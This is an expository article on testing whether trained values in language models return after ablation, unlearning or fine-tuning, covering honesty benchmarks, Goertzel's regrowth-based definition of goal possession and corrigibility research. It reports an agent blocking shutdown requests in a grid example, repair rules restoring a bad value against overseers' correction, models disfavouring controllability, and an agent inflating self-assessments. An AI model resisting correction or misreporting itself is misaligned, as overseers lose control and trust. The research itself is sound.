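# Testing whether trained values grow back after removal or perturbation

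## What it means to remove a trained value and watch for its return

Training gives language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, dispositions as well as knowledge. For instance, they tend to tell the truth and to refuse to help with crimes. A regrowth test is a proposed way to find out how stable such a disposition is. Researchers deliberately weaken or remove it, then later check whether it has come back. In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further and treats regrowth after deletion as the mark of a goal that a system really has. Hardly anyone has run the test on values themselves. Most of the relevant experiments deal with related things, such as factual knowledge or the habit of refusing dangerous requests.

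A trained value here means a disposition, acquired by a model in training, to favour certain outcomes or conduct across many situations. It is measured by how the model behaves. What the model says about itself can count as evidence, but it isn't enough on its own.

Honesty is a good example because it has a standard test, the MASK benchmark. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, MASK generally establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one example, the model knows that a product is under investigation for harmful substances and has to talk to a customer about it. A model that faithfully reports a false belief still counts as honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure of honesty as M(x_press) ≠ M(x), where M(x) is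 the model's answer to a neutral question, which matches its belief, and M(x_press) is its answer to the same question under pressure.

Hu and colleagues also showed that a model's honesty is easily weakened, even by training examples that have nothing to do with lying to customers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it further on a small dataset of wrong solutions to maths problems. On the MASK items that supply the relevant facts, its honesty score was 34.3, against 56.9 for a copy fine-tuned on correct solutions. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a similar gap, 38.0 against 55.1.

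Suppose someone leaves the damaged model alone for a month, or trains it on something else, and it then scores 50. The model has regained (50 − 34.3) / (56.9 − 34.3), or about 69%, of the honesty it lost. We can't tell much from that figure alone about how firmly the model holds the value, because very different processes can produce it.

### Where a model's values come from

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model will continue a scammer's letter as readily as a doctor's. The next stage is midtraining, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places between pretraining and post-training in the computing power it uses. The paper lists new subject areas and longer inputs among its purposes. Some developers also use midtraining to instill values.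 In alignment midtraining, which Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the model reads many documents describing the principles it should later act on.

Post-training then makes the model an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability the model gives to the answers in example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training in this order, starting with pretraining and midtraining, followed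 by SFT, preference tuning and RL.

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers released the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from each stage of training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, applies one test of values to successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. The longer account of the work, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, covers five checkpoints: the base model, two rounds of SFT (one on reasoning, one on ordinary instructions), DPO and RL. The test uses 43,960 user queries, each of which contains an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity". A second language model compares Olmo's answer with graded samples and rates it from 0 to 6 on each of the two values. The value with the higher rating wins. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the wins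 and losses into one score s per value, assuming that value i beats value j with probability e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

The ranking changed most in the second round of SFT and in DPO. It changed less in the round on reasoning, and least in RL, where Olmo's tasks reward only answers that a program can verify. The base model complied with harmful requests. SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, pushed safety-related values up, and DPO brought them down again, apparently without anyone intending it. (Olmo's base model has already gone through midtraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that stage from pretraining.)

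For many of the safety-related values, the sample answers that most strongly favour the value are refusals, so a model that refuses less often scores lower on all of them at once. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change under DPO to this effect. They also built a version of the test without refusals, and the safety-related values still tended to move together, though less. Anyone who reports that a value has returned would need to rule out the possibility that only refusal has returned.

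Other researchers have found that preference training has much less effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics like abortion and immigration. SFT settled these stances early. In one run, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. DPO on a popular preference dataset afterwards moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 0.13. This seems to be because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ more in style than in values. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. The effect of a training stage on a value therefore depends heavily on what its data reward, which makes the Olmo result less surprising.

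The same goes for RL. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT, and finds them remarkably similar on safety tests, although the team does not claim this holds for other model families. But in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's RL data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for truthfulness, fairness and similar traits. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, including MASK. When they used the same conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness, they found no significant gain on the ten evaluations they checked.

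A model's value therefore has no single original level to return to. Olmo's safety-related values, for example, were higher after SFT than after DPO, so anyone claiming that they had returned would have to specify which checkpoint's level they had returned to.

### What counts as measuring a value

The simplest method is to give models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, but the answers are a poor guide to what the models choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models a standard human values questionnaire and choices drawn from 3,000 real dilemmas posted on Reddit. The correlation between stated and chosen values averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for human volunteers. Changing the wording of the prompt also shifted the questionnaire scores more than the dilemma scores, by an average of 9.3% compared with 2.5%. *Mind the Gap*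 (2026) cites this kind of divergence as the reason recent work has moved from stated preferences to choices in detailed scenarios.

In a much starker case from Baines and colleagues, models dispatch trading ships and can follow either a charter of rules or the highest profit. The researchers midtrained one model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation the two versions still described and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates, so a regrowth test that relied on conversation would not have detected the loss.

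A model's choices in written scenarios are hypothetical, so some researchers give the model a task and watch what it does. Google DeepMind, for example, had Gemini speed up a program, timed by a script it was not allowed to edit, and counted how often it cheated. Other researchers study ordinary use. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, examines 308,210 conversations with Claude and defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to shape the model's answer. Many of these values show up mainly in particular contexts. For example, Claude tends to bring up healthy boundaries when people ask about relationships. A value's loss or return may therefore appear in one kind of situation but not in another.

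Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it runs. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and adding more of an honesty direction during a run changes behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three versions of this technique raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. But internal readings cannot replace behavioural tests. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that models navigating simple grid worlds often represent the relevant information more reliably than they act on it. (In that experiment, "values" means expected reward rather than honesty or fairness.) Similarly, a model that has started to lie might still have an honesty direction.

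Whatever the measure, the tests before and after removal have to use the same prompts, because a change in wording could look like a loss or recovery of the value. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) shifted the value rankings of eight models by prompting alone, and the large models moved more easily than the small ones.

### Three ways to weaken a value

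Ablation means switching off chosen parts of a network to see what depends on them. These can be neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) or directions in the network's activations. To ablate an honesty direction r of length 1, researchers replace each activation x with x − (x·r)r, which removes whatever x contains along r and leaves the rest. They can apply this subtraction as the model runs, so that the effect ends when they stop, or build it into the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. In cyclic ablation, they alternate ablation with further training.

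Unlearning means training or editing a finished model to try to remove a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour. One common method minimises −L_forget + λL_retain. The first term increases the model's error on examples of what it should lose, the second keeps the error low on everything else, and λ sets the balance. To remove honesty, researchers would use truthful answers given under pressure as the examples to forget. Values are probably harder to remove than facts, because truthful answers are part of nearly everything a model learned to do.

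Adversarial fine-tuning is further training intended to undo or reverse a trained behaviour. It can take very little data, as the charter experiment shows. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they mixed flawed medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset. When these answers made up 1% of the mixture, Qwen 2.5 7B lost a quarter of its honesty score and Llama 3.1 8B lost 8%. The direction of training also seems to matter. In the Olmo work, training on a sample of the preference pairs with the labels swapped pushed the model towards safety, and it moved values more than training on the same pairs with their original labels. Perturbations of the same size can therefore do unequal damage, and comparisons of recovery across values have to allow for that.

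### What does the restoring

A deployed model's weights normally don't change when it answers questions. If the damaged Llama model sits on a disk for a month, the same prompts will still get the same spread of answers, because the file can't repair itself. A removed value can therefore return only through computation while the model runs, memory that the surrounding software keeps, or new training.

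Goertzel concedes that in most present systems, nothing happens after someone deletes the goal. He makes an exception for agents with long-term memory, whose records of past work could restore a goal after someone erases its explicit statement. Some developers may also retrain models on the models' own conversations. Hu and colleagues simulated this, and honesty got worse when as few as 10% of the users were biased. A model retrained this way does change between tests, but through training, even if the training runs on a schedule with nobody watching.

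The four things that people might call a return differ in their cause. With tolerance, nothing brings the value back, because it never left. Say the honesty score is 55 right after the perturbation and 55 a month later. An experimenter who skipped the first test could mistake the later score for regrowth. Jagadeesh and colleagues have a partial example. After training on bad medical advice, their model with trait-focused RL lost 0.07 points on a set of alignment questions, while a model from before RL lost 0.46. This is a smaller loss rather than a recovery, and RL in general could be the cause, since the comparison model had no RL at all. Tolerance can also be uneven. Training on insecure code lowered Llama's score on the disinformation part of MASK from 71.2 to 36.8, while training on wrong maths, which did a lot of damage elsewhere, did not lower it.

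Compensation happens while the model runs, with no change to the weights after the perturbation. If researchers remove the honesty direction at one layer, later layers might rebuild it from information the ablation left in place, so the final answer is still truthful. This looks the same as tolerance from the outside, so researchers have to check the activations to see whether the ablation had an effect that other components then offset. An agent's memory can also compensate from outside the network. If the damaged model keeps a file of notes that includes an old instruction to report failed tests to the client, it may behave honestly whenever it reads the file. Deleting the file would show whether the honesty depended on it.

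Re-formation and relearning both need new training, during which the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, restores the value. They differ in their training data. If the damaged model trains on conversations in which an assistant tells customers the truth about a product, and its score climbs to 50, it has relearned honesty. A model that had never been honest might have learned it from the same conversations. If the damaged model instead trains on converting tables from one format to another, and its score still climbs, honesty has re-formed, and something already in the weights must have caused the recovery.

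A removed value might return when a model is trained on other values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, trained models on 15 values and found that instilling one also brings out related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training for carefulness might therefore bring back some honesty, even if the training data contains no examples of honesty.

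The line between the two is hard to draw because data that seem neutral often carry values. Bhatia and colleagues examined two datasets that developers use mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Among the sampled examples on value-laden topics, 72.3% in one dataset were neutral and 67% in the other took the supportive side. Models trained on each dataset leaned the same way as its examples. In the Olmo work, a 1% sample of a dataset predicted the shift in values about as well as the whole dataset, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly throughout the data. Filtering may not help much either, since Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

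A claim that a removed value has grown back needs a control, such as a similar model that never had the value, trained on the same data. If the value is honesty and the control becomes honest too, the honesty came from the data.

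## Defining a value by its power to regrow

In July 2026, while trying to make a small group of AI agents on a laptop better at keeping to their goals, Goertzel realised that he had never settled what it takes for an agent to have a goal at all. He approaches the question through a thought experiment called "delete the sentence". It starts with an AI system that seems to hold some value, such as honesty in inquiry. The experimenter erases the written statement of that value, which could be a line in a prompt or a clause in a constitution (a document of principles for the model to follow), and then watches what the system does.

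He distinguishes three degrees to which a system can have a goal. A goal is stored when the system contains a sentence expressing it. It is stable when constraints keep the system from drifting away from it while deliberately modifying itself. The system possesses the goal when, after someone deletes the sentence, its ordinary processes of reasoning, organising memories and repairing itself rebuild a roughly equivalent goal that again controls its behaviour. If the wording reappears but the system doesn't act on it, the goal is only stored again.

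Goertzel means something like a person's honesty. Honest people notice deception, find that evasion takes effort and remember how past lies hurt them, so losing any single belief would not make them dishonest. In mathematical terms, having the goal is an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

His earlier work on stability dealt with changes that a system chooses. Possession extends the same requirement to changes that happen to it, such as forgetting, damage and tampering. He treats them together because in practice deliberate change and accidental drift will be hard to tell apart in a system that rewrites itself.

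### Distance, repair and damage

Goertzel worked out the theory in a long technical paper and describes it in the post without equations. But the mathematical objects he names are standard, so we can write the conditions down.

The definition starts with a measure V, which Goertzel pictures as a dial, of how far the system is from securely holding the goal. V(x) is zero when, in state x, the goal is present throughout the system's memory and controls its behaviour. V rises as memories that support the goal go missing or lose their connection to action.

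A system possesses a value only if its ordinary operation brings V back down. The drift condition states this as E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε whenever V(x) is above zero, where x′ is the state that follows x after one round of normal operation, E is the average over chance, and ε is a fixed positive amount. Mathematicians call a measure that falls in this way a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used such functions to show that a moving system settles down without calculating the path it takes.

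Possession also requires a limit on the effect of damage. If damage of size s turns state x into state y, then V(y) ≤ V(x) + ω(s), where ω(s) shrinks to zero as s does. Goertzel calls this bound the lesion modulus. It rules out cases where a small amount of damage sends the system far from its goal.

So far the units of V are arbitrary. Goertzel's preferred measure is the expected recovery time T(x), the average number of rounds the system needs to return to zero from x. Starting from x, the system runs one round, which takes it to x′, and then needs T(x′) more rounds on average, so T(x) = 1 + E[T(x′)]. Rearranging gives E[T(x′)] = T(x) − 1, which is the drift condition with ε = 1. Conversely, any measure that falls by at least ε per round must reach zero within V(x)/ε rounds on average, so the recovery time is finite. Researchers can therefore time recoveries without first agreeing on how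 many lost memories equal one severed link. They would still have to check for cliffs by trying graded amounts of damage.

The test would involve copying the system into a sandbox and damaging the copy in controlled ways, by deleting the goal's explicit statement, erasing the memories behind it or cutting its links to action. Plotting recovery time against damage then gives two numbers, the speed of repair and how far a given amount of damage sets the system back. These numbers give the value's regenerative depth, meaning how much damage, and of what kinds, it can undergo and still return.

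Goertzel wants to use this number to predict recovery. Researchers would measure a value's depth using some kinds of damage, then test whether it predicts recovery from other kinds. The prediction could fail because a value might survive the loss of fifty memories but not the loss of one link to decision-making, in which case it would have a separate depth for each kind of damage. A commenter on Goertzel's post raised a related difficulty. If a system has many values and limited computing power, repairing one value may set back another, and the system may never return to its original state.

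### How small losses add up

In a running agent, damage, self-modification and repair all happen at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in each round, repair leaves a fraction p of the existing distance, and then new damage adds 0.2. A distance of d after one round becomes p·d + 0.2 after the next. The distance levels off at 0.2/(1 − p), where repair and damage cancel out. Suppose also that the value stops guiding behaviour once the distance passes 0.6.

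| Round | Distance with p = 0.5 | Distance with p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Ceiling | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With p = 0.5, the value is safe however long the process runs, but with p = 0.7 it fails in the seventh round. None of those seven rounds added more than 0.2, so an inspector who approved each change because it was small would have approved them all.

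Goertzel proposes comparing, before each change, how much repair will reduce the distance with how much the next round of change and damage will increase it. In the example, repair starting from a distance of 0.6 removes 0.3 when p = 0.5 but only 0.18 when p = 0.7, which is less than the 0.2 that change and damage add.

He calls the checkpoint that makes this comparison the gate, and the web of memories and connections from which a value can regrow the weave. A system needs both. Without a weave, even a system with a perfect gate would lose the value to ordinary wear in about 60 rounds, at 0.01 per round. A single approved change larger than 0.6 could remove the value from a system that has an excellent weave but no gate.

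The gate should therefore allow a modification when the value is healthy and block the same modification while the system is still recovering from the last one. Longer gaps between changes also permit bigger changes, a result Goertzel credits mainly to one of his agents. If the system with p = 0.7 gets two rounds of repair between changes instead of one, its ceiling drops from 0.67 to 0.39, and it would stay below 0.6 even with changes of 0.3.

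### From theory to a working system

When Goertzel wrote the post, he had the theory and a plan for building it into his own software, but no measurements. Monitoring one value in a single agent would have given him the first measurement of regenerative depth. The agents run on a system named OmegaClaw. Goertzel describes it in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as a language model that handles the conversation, joined to a symbolic memory, which stores explicit statements that a program can search and reason over.

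Under the plan, each core value gets its own region of that memory. The region holds the statement of the value, the memories that taught it, the judgements that give it force and the links that let it steer decisions. A few explicit rules repair the region. One derives the statement again if it is missing but the memories survive, and another reconnects the statement if it exists but no longer affects decisions. The dial keeps a running count of what is missing or disconnected. Each repair lowers the count, so repair has to finish eventually.

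The rules can fire in different orders, and Goertzel wants to check that every order ends in the same value. If two different values can regrow after the same damage, he concludes that the system never held a definite value. He also wants to reserve a minimum share of computing resources for repair, because an attacker could otherwise weaken a goal by depriving the repair process of them, without altering the goal directly.

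One problem with the plan is that such a system will regrow whatever its rules protect. A programmer could give the same region, memories and rules to a preference for writing dates in a particular format, and it might score as well as honesty does. Regrowth would then show that the repair software works, much as restoring a file shows that a backup works. That could be very useful to an engineer, but it is quite different from Goertzel's example of an honest person, because nobody stored a copy of that person's honesty.

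The dial also counts parts, but possession depends on whether the value controls behaviour. An agent could have every memory and link in place and still mislead a customer. Goertzel reports that a colleague asked one of the OmegaClaw agents to audit its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven as honestly as it could. Five turned out to be inflated, and the agent found none of them until another colleague challenged it. In a later message, the agent credited that colleague with catching two. This is one anecdote, told partly by the agent itself, but it gives some reason to worry that a dial that a system computes from its own records could miss similar errors. Someone outside would therefore have to test the behaviour as well.

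### Are a language model's goals bolted on?

Goertzel thinks most present systems would not regrow a deleted goal because their goals are "bolted on" from outside. In his view, a language model takes its goal from a prompt and could as easily pursue the opposite one, apart from guardrails that users can generally get around. In reinforcement learning, developers could replace the reward function and leave the network unchanged.

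He is largely right about prompts, but his argument about rewards is weaker. Replacing the reward function doesn't change a finished model until someone trains it again, so any disposition the old rewards produced remains. Unlike a prompt, that disposition isn't stored as text that someone could delete.

Experiments on character training support the distinction between prompted and trained dispositions. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models on each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful advice. They wrote about ten first-person statements per persona. They then used DPO to train each small model to prefer the answers of a larger model acting out those statements over its own answers without the statements. Finally, they fine-tuned each small model on 12,000 transcripts in which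 it reflected on its new character or talked to itself.

To measure the result, they had each model silently choose between two traits and act on its choice, and a second model judged which trait it had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards. The trained personas also resisted prompts designed to break role-play better than personas created with a system prompt or activation steering.

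So a trained character is harder to dislodge than a prompted one. But Maiya and colleagues installed the malicious persona by the same procedure as the loving one, which fits Goertzel's suspicion that the opposite goal would work just as well. Their robustness test also measured tolerance rather than regrowth, since they did not remove a persona and check whether it returned. Better evidence against the view that values are bolted on would come from models that resist steering partway through an answer, or that revert towards earlier behaviour under later training.

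Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026) comes closest to an actual "delete the sentence" experiment. The agent was an ordinary language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a persistent memory and a file describing its character. Tallam changed the description from careful and aware of uncertainty to concise and decisive. The agent then interacted with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and selected which interactions to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

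A judge model scored the agent's answers to five risky tasks, such as approving a vendor contract, for how strongly they showed the decisive character. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the edited description. After Tallam restored the original, the agent no longer had any instruction to be decisive, but the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68.

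This shows that a disposition can outlast its explicit statement in a plain language-model agent. It doesn't show regrowth, because the score never fell to the baseline and climbed back. The experiment also lacks an important control, an agent that kept the careful description throughout but served the same impatient users. That agent might have picked up the same memories and behaved the same way. The test was small, with five tasks and a single judge model.

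Whether the agent itself kept the disposition depends on what counts as the agent. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, points out that most of a language-model agent's capabilities are in its weights, but what makes up its self is far from clear. If the memory is part of the agent, Tallam's agent kept about two thirds of its decisiveness, but if only the weights count, the model was following its notes. Goertzel counts memory, which is why he thinks OmegaClaw agents can have goals while agents whose memory guides them less closely mostly can't.

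### Would a model choose to be aligned?

People also use the word "attractor" for a different idea, that AI systems would choose to become or remain aligned if they could modify themselves. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* tests this by asking 22 models from five companies how much they would want to be modified to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow". Each model rated each change from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want), usually five times. The author had scored how aligned each trait was, and calculated the correlation between those scores and the models' ratings.

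All the models opposed becoming more dishonest, harmful or power-seeking, but otherwise they differed a lot. The correlation was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.73 for GPT-5-Mini, but only 0.04 for Grok 4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the effect came from models favouring words that sound nice. Controlling for this lowered the correlations by 31% to 77% for every company's models except xAI's Grok models, whose correlations turned negative. The author concludes that most companies train for alignment, and that models wouldn't become aligned without that training.

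A commenter drew a different conclusion from the Grok result. If xAI had to deliberately train Grok away from the friendly pattern, there may already have been a pull towards it. The author replied that the pull can't be very strong if one company could overcome it. The comparison between companies doesn't settle this, because all of them trained their models towards some character.

As with the values questionnaires, the answers didn't always match behaviour. GPT-4o, which was notorious for sycophancy, opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic. Grok 4.1 gave "more scheming" both 1 and 5 on different runs. The author's idea of alignment also leans heavily towards control, so a model lost marks for wanting independence and gained them for wanting to be obedient or meek. The author proposes asking models which changes they oppose, then fine-tuning them in those directions to see whether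 the training is harder. This would be a better experiment and closer to a regrowth test.

In a more recent study, *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models rewrite the documents that guide them. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more diligently. This is encouraging for the idea of a friendly attractor in the sense of choice, and the evidence comes from edits the models made, not just answers to a questionnaire. But a model that writes a good rule when invited to might still lose the disposition in training and never recover it. A system could also regrow a goal automatically without any preference about its own future.

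In the survey, most models also gave high ratings to becoming more helpful, honest and ethical (averages between 3.9 and 5.0), but lukewarm or negative ratings to becoming more controllable, obedient or submissive (averages between 1.2 and 3.8). If such preferences affected how a model responded to retraining, it might resist attempts to correct it as well as attempts to corrupt it.

### Damage or correction?

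Possession raises the same problem even if the system has no preferences. A reader of Goertzel's post pointed out that the dial measures only movement away from the current attractor, not whether that movement is damage or a justified revision of the goal. A system that firmly possesses a bad value could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the value.

Suppose an agent has learned to keep customers happy by hiding bad news. Its overseers delete the instruction that led to this but leave a hundred memories of grateful customers. The repair rules derive the instruction again, and the agent goes back to hiding bad news. On Goertzel's measure, the value has recovered very well. The repair resists gradual change whether the value is good or bad. With p = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, overseers who push the value back by 0.2 each round will never move it past 0.4. They would need to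 push by more than 0.3 each round, remove the value in one large step, or turn off the repair.

AI safety researchers have long worried about a similar conflict. They call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, explains that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. But developers have good reason to change a goal if they specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or they have changed their minds.

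Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same were the goal made immune to updates sent through designated channels. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. The agent detours to press a button that blocks requests if its designers forbid it to refuse them, and goes out of its way to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting.

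Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse without penalty, to value each route as if the agent had refused, and to add a small bonus for accepting. If the direct route is worth 10, the detour 8 and the bonus 1, the agent does best by taking the direct route and accepting any request, for a total of 11, so it no longer has a reason to press the button.

This removes the incentive to resist, but it would not stop regrowth. An agent could accept every update without concealment or interference, and its memory processes could still rebuild the old goal a week later. Conversely, an agent whose goal exists only in a prompt might fight to keep the prompt but lose the goal for good once someone deletes it. Corrigibility in Hudson's sense concerns which actions a goal makes worthwhile, while possession concerns where the system's own processes lead. Hudson's main theorem also applies only to goals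 that place no value on their own survival, so it does not cover a system with an added goal of keeping its goals stable.

Some researchers doubt that the incentive is as general as Hudson suggests. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the underlying idea, that agents with very different goals will adopt the same intermediate aims, is too vague to have predicted much. If Arepo is right, we have less reason to expect agents to scheme against correction. But the reader's objection to Goertzel still holds, because a system built to repair its goals will do so whether or not it has an incentive to.

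An agent can also have reasons to welcome correction. In the off-switch game, a model of shutdown that Hudson discusses, the agent wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is, so it accepts a shutdown request as useful information. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly argues that persistence makes an agent useful on long projects but becomes dangerous if the agent treats a human's intervention as one more obstacle. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent comes into conflict with human control when it regards its goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value, which is how Goertzel's dial treats every departure from the goal.

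But overseers can be wrong too. The same paper cites Milli and colleagues, who found that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys them literally. And if someone stole a model and tried to remove its honesty, regrowth would be welcome. A system therefore needs some way to tell who is entitled to change its goals, or which changes are justified. These tests are different, because an authorised developer can make a bad change and a stranger can point out a real mistake.

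One way around the conflict is to make deference the value that regrows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps deference to humans separate from the task and ranks it strictly above the task, so that no amount of task success can outweigh it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and makes the agent's only goal to keep its principal, the person it serves, able to correct it. If such an agent regrew its goal after damage, its overseers would benefit, but they would depend on the new goal closely matching the old one. Goertzel requires only rough equivalence between the two, and a slight change in the agent's idea of who its principal is could make the arrangement fail.

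### What a gate and a metagoal can do

Goertzel does not want goals to stay fixed forever. At 18 he was sure he would never have children, and he now has five. He opposes only change that happens by accident or without supervision, which the gate is meant to catch. But as the reader noted, the gate compares the size of a disruption with the system's capacity for repair, so it would let a small corruption into a healthy system and refuse a large correction to one that is still recovering. People could examine the content of each change at the gate, but then they would be making the judgement, and the measure would only warn them about timing.

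A second possible reply comes from Goertzel's earlier work on metagoals, which are goals about how a system manages its other goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes two kinds. Under goal stability, the system's main goals stay roughly the same as it rewrites itself, while under moderated goal evolution they may change, but only at a measured pace.

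The mathematics of the first kind uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F(x) be the state that one round of self-modification produces from state x, and d(x, y) the distance between two states. If d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c·d(x, y) for some c below 1, then every round brings any two states closer together, and all starting states converge to the same fixed point. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over a system's states, and presents the proofs as sketches. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* uses a contraction condition to keep small disturbances to an agent's motives from growing into large differences in behaviour.

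The theorem makes the reader's objection more precise. Suppose each round halves the distance between a system's goal and its fixed point. If overseers move the goal and change nothing else, half of their correction is left after one round and about 3% after five. To make the correction last, they have to change F, which in an OmegaClaw agent means changing the memories and repair rules from which the goal regrows.

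Moderated goal evolution avoids this trap because the system settles into a steady pattern of change and no longer has to return to one fixed set of goals. Goertzel also draws on Schauder's theorem here, which guarantees under certain conditions that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or that repeated steps will lead to it. However, limiting the pace of change slows a justified correction as much as a corruption, and a system could still move towards terrible goals at a moderate pace.

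He suggests combining the two, so that the system lets its goals evolve when this seems feasible and falls back on stability when things are too uncertain. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent lets a human intervene because it is uncertain about the goal. The two proposals may involve different kinds of uncertainty, but a designer would need to decide which response takes priority when an agent doubts the goal itself.

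*Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, which Goertzel drew up shortly after the July conference, contains a more direct safeguard. It proposes test environments for self-improving agents, including one where a simple rule-based program decides what the agents may do. The learned parts of the system can speed up the program's reviews but can't obtain new permissions through argument. People keep the power to revise the system's motives. This arrangement would supply the missing judgement from outside the dial.

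It is in tension with the 2024 paper, which rejects unchangeable parts and guardrails for systems at or above human level. Goertzel expects the adaptable parts of such a system to find ways around the fixed ones, and expects the system to persuade or bribe others into changing them. His current agents are well below that level, so a fixed rule about who may change a goal could work for now. The rule would also have to give those people access to the memories and repair rules behind the goal, or the old goal could grow back.

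## Canalization, buffering and regeneration in biology

Biologists have been disturbing living things and watching what comes back for far longer than researchers have done so with language models, and their mistakes are as useful here as their findings. After 1998, many biologists took one result to mean that a protein called Hsp90 protects organisms against mutations. The result didn't support that conclusion, but an experiment in yeast didn't show why until 2016.

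### Valleys on a hillside

Animals of the same species grow up with different genes and in different conditions, yet most turn out much the same. The biologist Conrad Hal Waddington called this tendency canalization in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942). A canalized trait reaches the same end result despite small variations in genes or environment. Waddington thought natural selection had produced this reliability by favouring development that corrects for disturbances.

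Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with valleys that lead to different outcomes, such as an eye or an ear. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the floor of its valley. A harder push sends it over the ridge into another valley. In mice, for example, the face develops normally as long as the gene Fgf8 is at least about 40% as active as usual. Below that level, further reductions affect the face much more. An experimenter who tried only mild reductions would not find this threshold.

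Waddington also called this homeorhesis. As Sato (2018) explains in *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms*, he wanted to distinguish it from homeostasis, which holds some physiological state constant. Someone who gets cold and warms up again has returned to an earlier state. An embryo disturbed on its third day returns to its path of development instead, and by the tenth day it looks like any other ten-day-old embryo.

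In a regrowth test on a finished model, the obvious comparison is the model's own score before the damage. A model that is still in training should instead be compared with an undamaged copy that gets the same further training. Suppose a half-trained model has an honesty score of 40, damage lowers it to 30, and it reaches 50 by the end of training. It has passed its old score, but if the undamaged copy has reached 60, the damaged model is still 10 points behind, as it was right after the damage.

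### Breeding flies with a broken vein

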